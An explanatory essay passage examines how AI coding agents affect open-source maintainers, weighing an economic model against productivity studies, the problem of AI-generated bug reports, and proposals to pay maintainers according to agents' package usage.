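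404 Media raised the same worry in a question under its headline: if the maintainers of small projects give up, "who will produce the next Linux?" Linus Torvalds started Linux as a hobby when he was a student. He didn't need an audience to start, but Linux became important because thousands of people joined him. The economists' model doesn't include people joining a project in this way. Each package has one developer, and new developers appear whenever the reward is high enough. If AI mainly reduces the number of people who grow into maintainers, the harm will come years after the visits stop, and salaries won't entirely prevent it.

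### Too much of the wrong contact

Most of the maintainers who spoke to Learner complained of too much contact. Stenberg's bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws in curl, had run for years, and its largest payment was $4,660. Checking a report takes an expert's time even when the flaw is imaginary, and AI made plausible reports almost effortless to produce. When Stenberg announced the end of the scheme in January 2026, he said that debunking the reports took a serious mental toll and could take a long time. *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, a blog post by a programmer who manages more than 300 projects, includes a complaint that people who sent such reports to curl would argue hard for their finding but wouldn't write a fix or help improve the software over time.

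When Steve Ruiz closed tldraw to outside contributions, also in January, he objected partly to the poor quality of the AI-written code he had to read. He also asked why, if writing the code is now the easy part, he would want someone else to write it. He can run the same agent himself, and he knows what tldraw needs. Reviewing a beginner's pull request used to be worthwhile partly because the beginner learned from it and might return, but someone who just passes on an agent's work learns much less.

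Other maintainers have made the same trade on a smaller scale. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) cites the programming language Zig, whose maintainers put a warning against language models among the options for reporting a problem. GitHub now lets projects turn off pull requests altogether. In February, Whitacre expected such measures, along with a scheme in which trusted contributors vouch for newcomers, to reduce the problem "relatively soon", but maintainers were still complaining in July.

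Maintainers also have less time to handle contributions. Scientific American describes a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper indicating that AI can lead open-source developers to spend less time reviewing code and managing bug lists, and more time writing code. Guido van Rossum told Learner that reviews have also become more tedious, because AI models tend to change parts of a file unrelated to the problem.

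Even so, AI-written contributions are not always worthless. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 code repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. The share of commits that declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, and somebody thought those changes good enough to include in the packages. The true share is higher because many people don't declare their use of AI. Some of the declared commits, though, must come from maintainers using agents themselves.

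In early 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown security flaws in open-source libraries. Hackaday's claim that AI models wouldn't submit usable bug reports was therefore wrong, at least for models run by experts. But a correct report may mean more work for a volunteer than a false one, since the volunteer has to fix the flaw as well as read the report.

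### Why the burden of review is different

The flood of reports is a separate harm from the one the economists describe, partly because different people cause it. Many of those who send reports to curl may not use the software seriously.

The two problems also affect different terms in the economists' equations. Losing users' attention lowers the reward per user. Extra reviewing raises the cost of releasing a package, which in the paper includes its upkeep. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows what happens when the reward halves or the cost doubles, at the paper's usual values and without any productivity gain from AI.

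| Change | Reward per user halves | Cost of release and upkeep doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | −58% | −8% |
| Variety | −50% | −50% |
| Average quality | −6% | +22% |
| User welfare | −41% | −23% |

Half the packages disappear either way. When upkeep becomes more expensive, however, people start almost as many projects as before but release only the better ones, because only those attract enough users to be worth the trouble. Users have fewer packages to choose from, but those packages are better on average.

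That is probably too optimistic about the reports and pull requests maintainers receive. The equations give every package the same upkeep cost, but people looking for a bounty or something to put on their CV go to famous projects like curl and Python. If the burden grows with a project's popularity, it effectively reduces the reward per user, and the left-hand column becomes the better guide.

The burden can also cause the loss of contact that the economists predict. Suppose the calendar's maintainer receives ten bug reports a month, each taking an hour to check, and two of them save ten hours of work each. Checking them all takes ten hours and saves twenty. If AI adds twenty worthless reports, checking takes thirty hours and still saves only twenty. The maintainer would then do better to stop accepting reports, even though that means losing the two useful ones.

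A simple count of engagement would not show this. Reports would triple at first, which would look like growing interest in the project, and then drop to zero when the maintainer closed the channel. The remedies also differ. More visitors to its documentation would help Tailwind Labs sell its designs, whereas Stenberg needs fewer reports or someone else to read them.

The worthless contributions also damage the reputation that good ones used to earn. An employer who saw an accepted change to Python on a CV could once assume that the applicant understood the code. If an agent may have written the change, it helps the applicant less, even one who wrote it by hand. Ruiz told Learner that the social contract around contributing was "just obliterated". Programmers who contribute to open source in the hope of a better job could lose much of their incentive even if the number of visitors to the project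 doesn't fall.

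## Whether cheaper software makes up for the loss

Users could still be better off if AI made software useful enough to outweigh the effects of maintainers' lost income and reputation. Koren and colleagues call the productivity gains "real and large", but conclude that they can't make up for the loss if maintainers earn only from direct engagement. Hackaday's writer was just as pessimistic about open source, but doubted that there were any gains.

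How big the gain would have to be follows from the economists' equations, although they don't work it out themselves. Users break even when AI multiplies the usefulness of each package by

$$u = \left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{-1/\sigma}$$

If 70% of use is mediated and no revenue is protected, the gain needed to make up for the loss is 0.3 to the power of −2/3, or about 2.2. The gain in the economists' example is only 1.49. If half of maintainers' reward is protected, a gain of 1.33 is enough.

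### Hackaday's evidence

Hackaday's writer relied on two figures, 41% more bugs and a 19% loss of productivity. Both come from tools that programmers have since replaced.

The first is from Uplevel's 2024 report *Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?* Uplevel sells software that measures how engineering teams work. It compared 351 developers at its customers who had access to GitHub Copilot with 434 similar developers who didn't, in the first months of 2023 and again a year later. The developers with access produced about as many pull requests as before, but the rate of bugs in them rose by 41%.

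Uplevel knew who had access to Copilot but not who used it, and it described the results as "observational" and "not causal". Teams that got Copilot may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how many bugs they had. The study ended in April 2024, before the term "vibe coding" existed, though Hackaday's writer applied the term to it.

The second figure comes from a much better-designed study. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial they ran for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut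 it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

The trial's participants knew their code unusually well, so an assistant could help them less than it could help the bakery's developer, who has never read a calendar package's code. The trial also ended in June 2025.

In the economists' model, people switch to agents because agents are useful to them, so poor tools would do open source less harm. If working through an agent took 19% longer on average, the paper's adoption formula would put the share of use that goes through agents at about 37% instead of 70%, and users would be 16% worse off instead of 36%. Hackaday's doubts add to the economists' worries only if people adopt tools that don't help them. The trial makes this conceivable, since its participants thought they were working faster. If 70% of use went through agents that gave users no benefit, users would be about 59%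 worse off.

### What newer measurements show

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since their ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more and from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but an agent two. Leaving out such tasks hides the largest time savings, so METR thinks the true gain is probably higher. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off.

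Two other METR studies estimated larger time savings, but from weaker evidence. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher had an AI model read 5,305 coding sessions by seven colleagues and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and the researcher treats these figures as soft upper limits.

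METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in an hour instead of a week, for example, hasn't gained a week's worth of value if they would never have made the chart otherwise.

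Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the trial was finding a slowdown, though in a different group. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see the finished work of two, and judged that both had exaggerated.

The largest study, by Demirer and colleagues, used records of what developers did and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Commits rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised lines changed by 741% but releases by only about 20%. Some of this could reflect people trying new tools when they are busy anyway. To check this, the economists looked at developers who adopted Docker,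 a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting rise in commits of 23%, compared with 109% for agents used alongside a programmer.

They attribute the shrinkage to the work that people still do between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of this work consists of mechanical tasks that AI isn't good at. Later models may well take over more of it.

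The table puts these results into the paper's formulas, assuming 70% of use is mediated. It treats each result as a measurement of u, which is a generous assumption because none of the studies compares direct and mediated use of the same package.

| Measurement | Gain | Users' welfare, no revenue protected | Users' welfare, half protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks take 19% longer (Becker and colleagues) | 0.84 | −67% | −40% |
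| Tasks take 18% less time (METR) | 1.22 | −49% | −10% |
| Releases up 30% (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3 | −46% | −3% |
| Projects up 50% (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.5 | −36% | +14% |
| Value of work, self-reported (METR) | 1.4 to 2 | −41% to −12% | +6% to +58% |
| Speed of work, self-reported (METR) | 3 | +40% | +149% |

Only self-reported speed exceeds the 2.2 needed to cover the loss in the economists' worst case, so most of this evidence supports their claim that the gain falls short there. If half of the reward is protected, users roughly break even or do better on every measurement from 2026 except METR's repeat trial, which probably understates the gain. Uncertainty about maintainers' income therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about AI.

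These measurements are also going out of date quickly. Malo and colleagues count a dozen models released in September 2026 alone, all newer than any in the table. METR's respondents expected a gain of 2.5 times by March 2027, which would leave users better off even in the worst case if mediated use stayed at 70%. But mediated use would probably rise, since better agents attract more use. At 90%, the gain would have to reach about 4.6 times to make up for the loss.

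### Generated code instead of packages

Programmers who were optimistic about AI mostly argued that it changes what people need from open source. In msolujic's Hacker News thread, a commenter who works on medical device software called it "a huge plus" that an agent can write a small function instead of installing a package. In that field, every outside package brings security checks and regulatory paperwork. The commenter guessed that programmers could do without more than 90% of the packages on npm, the main collection for JavaScript.

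Another reader pointed out that if people keep finding security holes in a package, it probably does something complicated, and generated code that does the same thing could have holes too. An agent could easily write the bakery's calendar and the initial time-zone rules, but governments change their clocks, and somebody has to notice and update the rules, which one person can do for everyone who uses a shared package.

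The economists' model doesn't include such users. If a fifth of users stopped using packages, its formulas imply that the total reward would fall by a fifth, and so would the variety available to everybody else. The people who left would presumably be happier with their own code. The need for open source would shrink along with the supply, but the losses would fall on those who still depended on packages.

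The user arjie had an agent write a substitute for something a friend found on GitHub, and now often prefers a small project's feature list and introductory text to its code. This is the reverse of mediated use, because arjie reads the documentation but never installs the package. Reading the documentation could still lead someone to buy a paid product or earn the author some recognition.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that five coding agents proposed to established projects. About 22% of the changes included new code that loaded at least one outside package, but only 1.3% added a package to the project's list of dependencies. The agents were therefore still using packages, mainly ones the project probably already had. Twist and Zhang suspect that the agents were reluctant to add more partly because they struggled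 with installation. The data ends in November 2025 and doesn't show how often an agent wrote its own code where a person would have installed a package.

Surveys suggest that much home-made software is small. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 Stack Overflow survey in which 77% of the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house said they write small scripts. In a McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the same thing with agents. That finding concerns paid software, so it shows only that some organisations choose to build software instead of buying it. They may have used many open-source packages in what they built.

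### Private copies and first projects

Other commenters liked how easily they could now change open-source software for themselves. Learning someone else's code used to take so long that few bothered. One wrote that it is much easier to adjust "the last 10%" with an agent. Another thought that projects had encouraged people to make their own changes by making it so tedious to get a change accepted.

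The bakery's developer could have an agent correct the calendar in her own copy to stop it skipping 29 February. Her customers benefit at once, but the next bakery's copy still has the fault. Programmers have often offered their changes to the original project to avoid reapplying them to each new version, and agents make that easier too. Private copies don't reduce the need for the original, which still supplies the other 90%, but they may leave it with fewer improvements. The model can't represent this because its users never contribute anything.

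The third argument, and the most hopeful for open source itself, is that AI brings in new contributors. One Hackaday reader, a programmer for more than 30 years, had never thought writing a complete application was worth the effort, but then published a first open-source project with AI's help. The maintainer jph was happy to tidy up newcomers' code by hand.

The Hackaday reader was new to publishing open source but not to programming. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, Simone Daniotti and colleagues found that less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive. AI may therefore bring in more experienced programmers with an old idea than complete beginners.

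"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" includes part of this effect, since cheaper development attracts more developers in its model. There would be more open source than the paper predicts if AI also made packages easier to release.

A smaller group of commenters, by contrast, said they had stopped publishing code, or had become reluctant to, because they didn't want AI companies to train on it. One had been content to give his work to humanity but not to "a for-profit company". The model leaves out this motive too. It would reduce the supply of open source even if every user still read the documentation, though a handful of comments can't show how common it is.

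### Whether new projects suffer most

Koren expected AI to hurt new projects more than established ones through the "cold start problem". New projects struggled long before coding agents. In their preprint, Koren and colleagues note that only 10.32 million of about 125 million GitHub repositories (where people store a project's code) had ever received a star. Of the 840,419 JavaScript projects they found on npm, fewer than half had ever been used in another project.

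A little popularity doesn't seem to help much either. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) took 622 Python packages that were new in April 2023 and had acquaintances star a random 100 of them. For 25 of those, they also bought 50 stars each. Three months later, they detected no effect on downloads. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the typical package's download count from about 20 to 100, and again detected no effect. The boosts were small, so a larger one might have worked, but a new developer could rarely get even that much honestly.

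Agents could make the problem worse by favouring packages that are already popular, as models did in Batikas's tests. Hackaday's writer was almost certain that AI would in practice use only the most common packages.

Twist and Zhang's data contradicts that stronger claim. The agents they studied loaded 3,988 different outside packages, a much wider range than earlier researchers saw when they gave models small, self-contained exercises. Well-known packages still dominated. React, a tool for building web pages, appeared in about 36% of the JavaScript and TypeScript changes that loaded any outside package, and the testing tool pytest appeared in about 42% of the Python ones.

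The wide range may reflect the projects more than the agents' preferences, because an agent working on an existing program tends to use whatever is already there. The packages agents add are a better test of those preferences. Twist and Zhang counted 1,119 different packages among 2,128 additions, but much of that variety came from a few changes that set up whole new projects. They also had no comparable sample of human programmers, who like React and pytest too. The evidence so far suggests that models favour popular packages, but less strongly when they work inside a real project.

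A new calendar package is at a particular disadvantage when an agent doesn't search the web, because packages released after the model was trained aren't in its training data.

New projects also face more competition for people's attention. Developers announce their work on Hacker News in posts marked "Show HN". According to Malo and colleagues, these posts rose from 823 a month in early 2022 to an average of 3,846 a month in the year to autumn 2026, and from 3.3% to 12.9% of all posts. So a new project could find it harder to get noticed even if agents had no preferences.

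### More projects since the paper

By the usual counts, open source has grown since January 2026. Malo and colleagues report that developers sent new code to public GitHub projects 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth had previously averaged 15% a year. GitHub gained 13.7 million accounts in that quarter, more than twice its average in 2023 and 2024. Over the latest twelve months in their data, which began before the preprint came out, people created 67% more public repositories than in the previous twelve.

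New packages are closer to what the economists mean by open source, because their developers have made the effort to publish them for others. Growth had slowed after ChatGPT appeared and sped up again after the first coding agents arrived in February 2025. On crates.io, which holds packages for the language Rust, annual growth rose from 19% to 123%. On PyPI, the Python equivalent, it rose from 1% to 23%, which only returned it to about its rate before ChatGPT. The acceleration remained when Malo and colleagues excluded Python projects that didn't release a second version within 90 days.

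Coding agents are probably responsible for some of this increase. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) cites work by Robbes and colleagues, who found agents in close to 30% of GitHub projects in early 2026 and in 76% of new ones. But Malo and colleagues warn that spam, changes to the registries' rules and a growing number of programmers could also have raised the counts.

The two main theorems in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" predict that the number of published packages stays the same or falls, but it has grown. A likely reason is that AI has made publishing easier, which the January model rules out. In that model, halving the cost of releasing a package doubles the number of packages as long as the reward doesn't fall. The growth is also a reason to doubt 404 Media's report that a collapse was already under way in early 2026.

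In autumn 2026, the makers of the Craft suite set out to recreate Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other commercial programs as open source. After 12 days of public work, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code, most of it apparently written with AI. It had also attracted bug reports and other issues from 2,075 outsiders, which shows that a project built largely by agents can draw plenty of human contact. The suite is weaker evidence against a later decline in open source, because code is now so easy to produce that a large project no longer implies a finished one. According to the suite's own roadmaps, the typical program was about 50% ready for real work.

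Software use has grown less than supply. In the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, a growing share of new applications had almost no users. The supply of new ones rose sharply in Apple's App Store but changed little on SourceForge, a long-established site for open-source programs.

Counts of new projects also leave out how long anyone maintains them. In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, Malo and colleagues found a median of four contributors for newer projects and 167 for those created before ChatGPT, though the older projects had had years longer to attract contributors. A registry counts a package when it is published and usually keeps listing it after its maintainer has stopped responding. The number of maintained packages could therefore fall while all of these counts kept rising.

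## Whether AI companies should pay maintainers by use

Someone has to maintain these new packages for years after their release. Koren and colleagues want the companies that sell coding agents to pay for part of that work, according to how much their agents use each package. They call this "Spotify for open source", after the music streaming service.

### From a usage log to a payment

Spotify pays each rights holder in proportion to its share of monthly streams in each market, according to ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*. A record company with half of American streams gets half of the American payout.

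The economists only outline the open-source version. An AI company would log which packages its agents load into users' projects, set aside part of its subscription revenue and divide that money among maintainers by use. The economists argue that audited package data would be cheap to collect and would hardly intrude on users' privacy, because coding assistants can already identify the packages they import and AI companies already meter usage in fine detail for other purposes.

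Suppose an AI company earns $10 million a month from coding subscriptions and puts 1% of it, or $100,000, into a pool. Its agents choose three packages a million times in total that month, so each choice is worth ten cents. The calendar also installs the date package and the time-zone package it depends on. All the figures here are invented, and the last column is rounded.

| Package | Loads | Payment if only chosen packages count | Payment if dependencies count too |
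|---|---|---|---|
| Web framework | 900,000 | $90,000 | $76,300 |
| Calendar | 90,000 | $9,000 | $7,600 |
| Colour picker | 10,000 | $1,000 | $800 |
| Date package | 90,000 | Nothing | $7,600 |
| Time-zone package | 90,000 | Nothing | $7,600 |

Because the pool is fixed, a maintainer's payment also depends on how much people use everything else. If the web framework were loaded twice as often and nothing else changed, the calendar's $9,000 would fall to about $4,700.

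### How much money it would take

Koren and colleagues write that revenue sharing would nearly eliminate the "vibe discount", which is what maintainers lose when a user switches to an agent. That depends on the size of the pool, and they don't suggest a size.

Their formulas allow a rough calculation. Suppose that everything maintainers gained from users before AI was worth $1 billion a year (another invented figure), and that all of it depended on direct engagement. If 70% of use went through agents, maintainers would lose $700 million a year. The pool would have to pay them about $590 million a year to keep as many people starting projects as before, but only about $250 million to leave users no worse off.

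The percentage Spotify pays out is a poor guide to what AI companies should pay maintainers. Spotify paid the music industry $11 billion in 2025, or 70% of its revenue, according to TechRadar's *‘20 years ago, this industry was fighting for survival’* (2026). But Spotify mainly sells access to music, whereas a coding subscription also has to cover the AI model and the computers that run it.

Maintainers lose recognition and bug reports as well as money. If AI companies published their usage logs, the calendar's maintainer could at least show an employer how many projects include the calendar. But the maintainer would not learn from the logs or the payment that the calendar skips 29 February.

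### The comparison with musicians

Hackaday objected that about 80% of artists on Spotify rarely have their tracks played and so earn almost nothing. The figure is about right. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly 80% of artists on Spotify have fewer than 50 monthly listeners* calculated in 2022 that 78.4% of the 8 million artists there had audiences that small. Spotify has since begun requiring at least 1,000 streams in 12 months before it pays because, as Owsinski explains, bank fees were taking too much of the smallest payments.

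Newer figures look even worse. Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) reports that about 13 million people had uploaded music by early 2026, but only 303,200 artists, or 2.3% of that number, generated more than $1,000 in 2025. The thresholds it lists imply that at least $4 billion of the $11 billion went to about 13,800 artists and their labels and publishers.

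Most of the 13 million aren't trying to make a living from music, though. Nearly 8 million have released fewer than ten songs. Spotify estimates that about 250,000 are professionals or hope to be, and that more than 30% of those generated over $10,000. Spotify has an interest in a flattering estimate, but it is reasonable to leave out people who uploaded one song for their friends. It is also reasonable to leave out the many GitHub repositories that only their owners have looked at.

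Paying maintainers by use would be consistent with the economists' purpose even though payments would be unequal, because the rewards they want to replace were unequal too. In their model, a package with twice as many users has always earned twice as much. The most-used fifth of released packages would receive about 45% of the money in the model, and probably more in reality, since downloads seem to be more concentrated than the model assumes.

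Hackaday's other, stronger objection was that it expected the money to go to whichever packages are most common in the models' training data. Models do seem to favour popular packages, at least outside established projects, so payment by use would send them more of the money. It would also do little for the new and marginal projects that Koren worries about most. At ten cents a load, a package that agents load 100 times a month would earn $10 a month.

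### What counts as use

The table shows that who gets paid depends heavily on whether dependencies count as use. If they don't, the maintainers of the time-zone rules get nothing, although the app can't work without those rules. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" doesn't discuss how the payment scheme should handle such infrastructure.

Counting every installed package would let the calendar's maintainer earn more by splitting it into ten small packages that always install together. With the other dependencies left out, the calendar's total payment would rise from $9,000 to about $49,700. An auditor could try to weight packages by size or importance, but maintainers would then argue about the weights.

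Some people would fake usage. At ten cents a download, the phantom packages registered under names that AI models had made up would have earned about $12,000. Auditing the data, as the economists urge, would partly address this. A company could also divide each subscriber's contribution only among the packages that subscriber uses. If $1 of a monthly fee goes to maintainers, someone who has an agent load their own package all day would get back at most $1 a month.

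Money paid to a project still has to reach its contributors. In a March 2026 discussion on Slashdot, one reader asked sarcastically what share the pseudonymous contributors would get. The reader hadn't wanted money for their own contributions, and thought that anyone who objects to companies profiting from their code should write that into the licence.

A log of loaded packages would miss cases where an agent writes its own version of a package. Whitacre mentions that Steve Faulkner of Cloudflare rebuilt all of Next.js in a week. People who use his version would not add to Next.js's count, however much that version's design owes to the original. Maintainers could protect their projects by making them less open. The blog post *AI and AGPL licensing* (2026) asks whether they should adopt the AGPL, a stricter open-source licence, or keep their test suites private, since tests make a program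 easier to copy.

Paying maintainers by use could make copying more common. A company that owed ten cents for every load would save money if its agents wrote the calendar themselves. If it paid a fixed percentage of its revenue instead, it would owe the same amount whatever its agents loaded.

### Why rival companies would join

According to Koren and colleagues, the scheme needs "coordination among AI providers rather than new technology". Whitacre had tried to arrange something similar a couple of years earlier, when he proposed that cloud companies add a line for open source to their customers' invoices. He talked to a few candidates and learned that "coordination and will" are "quite costly". He also points out that musicians don't love Spotify.

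SlashGear likewise saw getting AI companies to join as the real challenge, but thought joining might be in their interest, since Koren had warned that vibe coding would decline along with open source. That gives AI companies a shared interest in paying, but each would still prefer that the others pay. Suppose four equally large companies rely on the same packages. If one pays $1 million into the pool, it gets only a quarter of the benefit, and rivals that don't pay can undercut its prices. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers may not pay a subscription.

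A tax would solve this problem, because no company could opt out. Whitacre considers a line on an invoice voluntary, though he thinks it would feel more like a tax than other voluntary schemes do. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that companies will ever give enough "unless it is forced, taxed". But a government would still have to decide which projects deserve the money and whether to pay them by use.

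### Grants, other income and heise's reading

The economists also recommend grants from foundations, companies and governments. In their model, a grant's effect depends on what it pays for. Grants for infrastructure, one of their examples, lower the cost of building software, which brings in more developers but does not increase the number of packages released. A grant that covers upkeep would increase it.

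"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" also suggests income that doesn't depend on direct engagement, such as enterprise licences, but says this "cannot prevent collapse" if people who use agents contribute nothing. Under the paper's own formula, however, if 40% of maintainers' reward is protected, the variety of open-source software never falls below 40% of its old level, even if everyone uses agents.

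None of these remedies is a compulsory fee for using open-source software, although the introduction to Masiero's article for heise presents one as the study's recommendation. The body of the article is closer to the paper, describing a "paid open-source model" that distributes revenue to maintainers. It then reports the economists' appeal for new business models and adds, in its own words, "for example, through paid offerings".

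The misreading has some basis, since "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" mentions enterprise licences and fees for AI companies. But charging everyone would conflict with the licences that make software open source. Charging some users is more common. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer describes an "open source maintenance fee" as one way to fund projects with significant commercial use.

### What AI companies paid in 2026

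AI companies did give money to open source in 2026, mostly for security:

- In January, Anthropic gave the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, partly to protect users of PyPI from attacks through the packages they install.
- In March, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to two security programmes, as the Linux Foundation (2026) announced. AWS contributed $2.5 million of it.
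- GitHub added $5.5 million in funding and credits for Microsoft's cloud service to its own security fund, according to Particle.news' *Tech Giants Commit $12.5 Million to Linux Foundation Effort*.
- With Project Glasswing, its scheme for securing software with a new model, Anthropic donated $2.5 million to the same two programmes and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, shared with large companies. The Apache Software Foundation used a $1.5 million gift from Anthropic, apparently the same one, to start a $10 million initiative on responsible AI.

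Excluding GitHub's fund, which mixes money with credits, these gifts total at most $18 million, and less if any announcements overlap. That is less than 0.3% of the estimated $7.7 billion that organisations put into open source each year.

The money helps maintainers deal with the flood of security reports but doesn't replace lost visitors. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, said that "grant funding alone" would not be enough even to deal with the reports, and that overworked maintainers needed help sorting through them.

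Anthropic and OpenAI also offered maintainers six months of their $200-a-month subscriptions. Willison (2026) reports in *Codex for Open Source* that Anthropic asked for at least 5,000 GitHub stars or a million npm downloads. Anthropic's offer covered up to 10,000 people, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic and OpenAI are battling for the best open source maintainers*, so it was worth up to $12 million at list prices. It was also good marketing, because influential maintainers might keep paying after the six months.

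None of these payments depends on how often agents load a package, although Anthropic's download threshold comes close. A small project would have a better chance with donors outside the big AI companies. Sentry, which sells software for finding errors and employed Whitacre when he wrote about the preprint, raised its annual open-source budget from $750,000 to $1 million in October (Miricioiu, 2026, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*). The Indian broker Zerodha gives up to $1 million a year through FLOSS/fund, which is open to projects "big and small" (*Funding for Free and Open Source projects*). *OSS Grants* (rauchg, 2025) lists 35 grants of $1,000 each, including one to the maintainer of two libraries for sound and animation.
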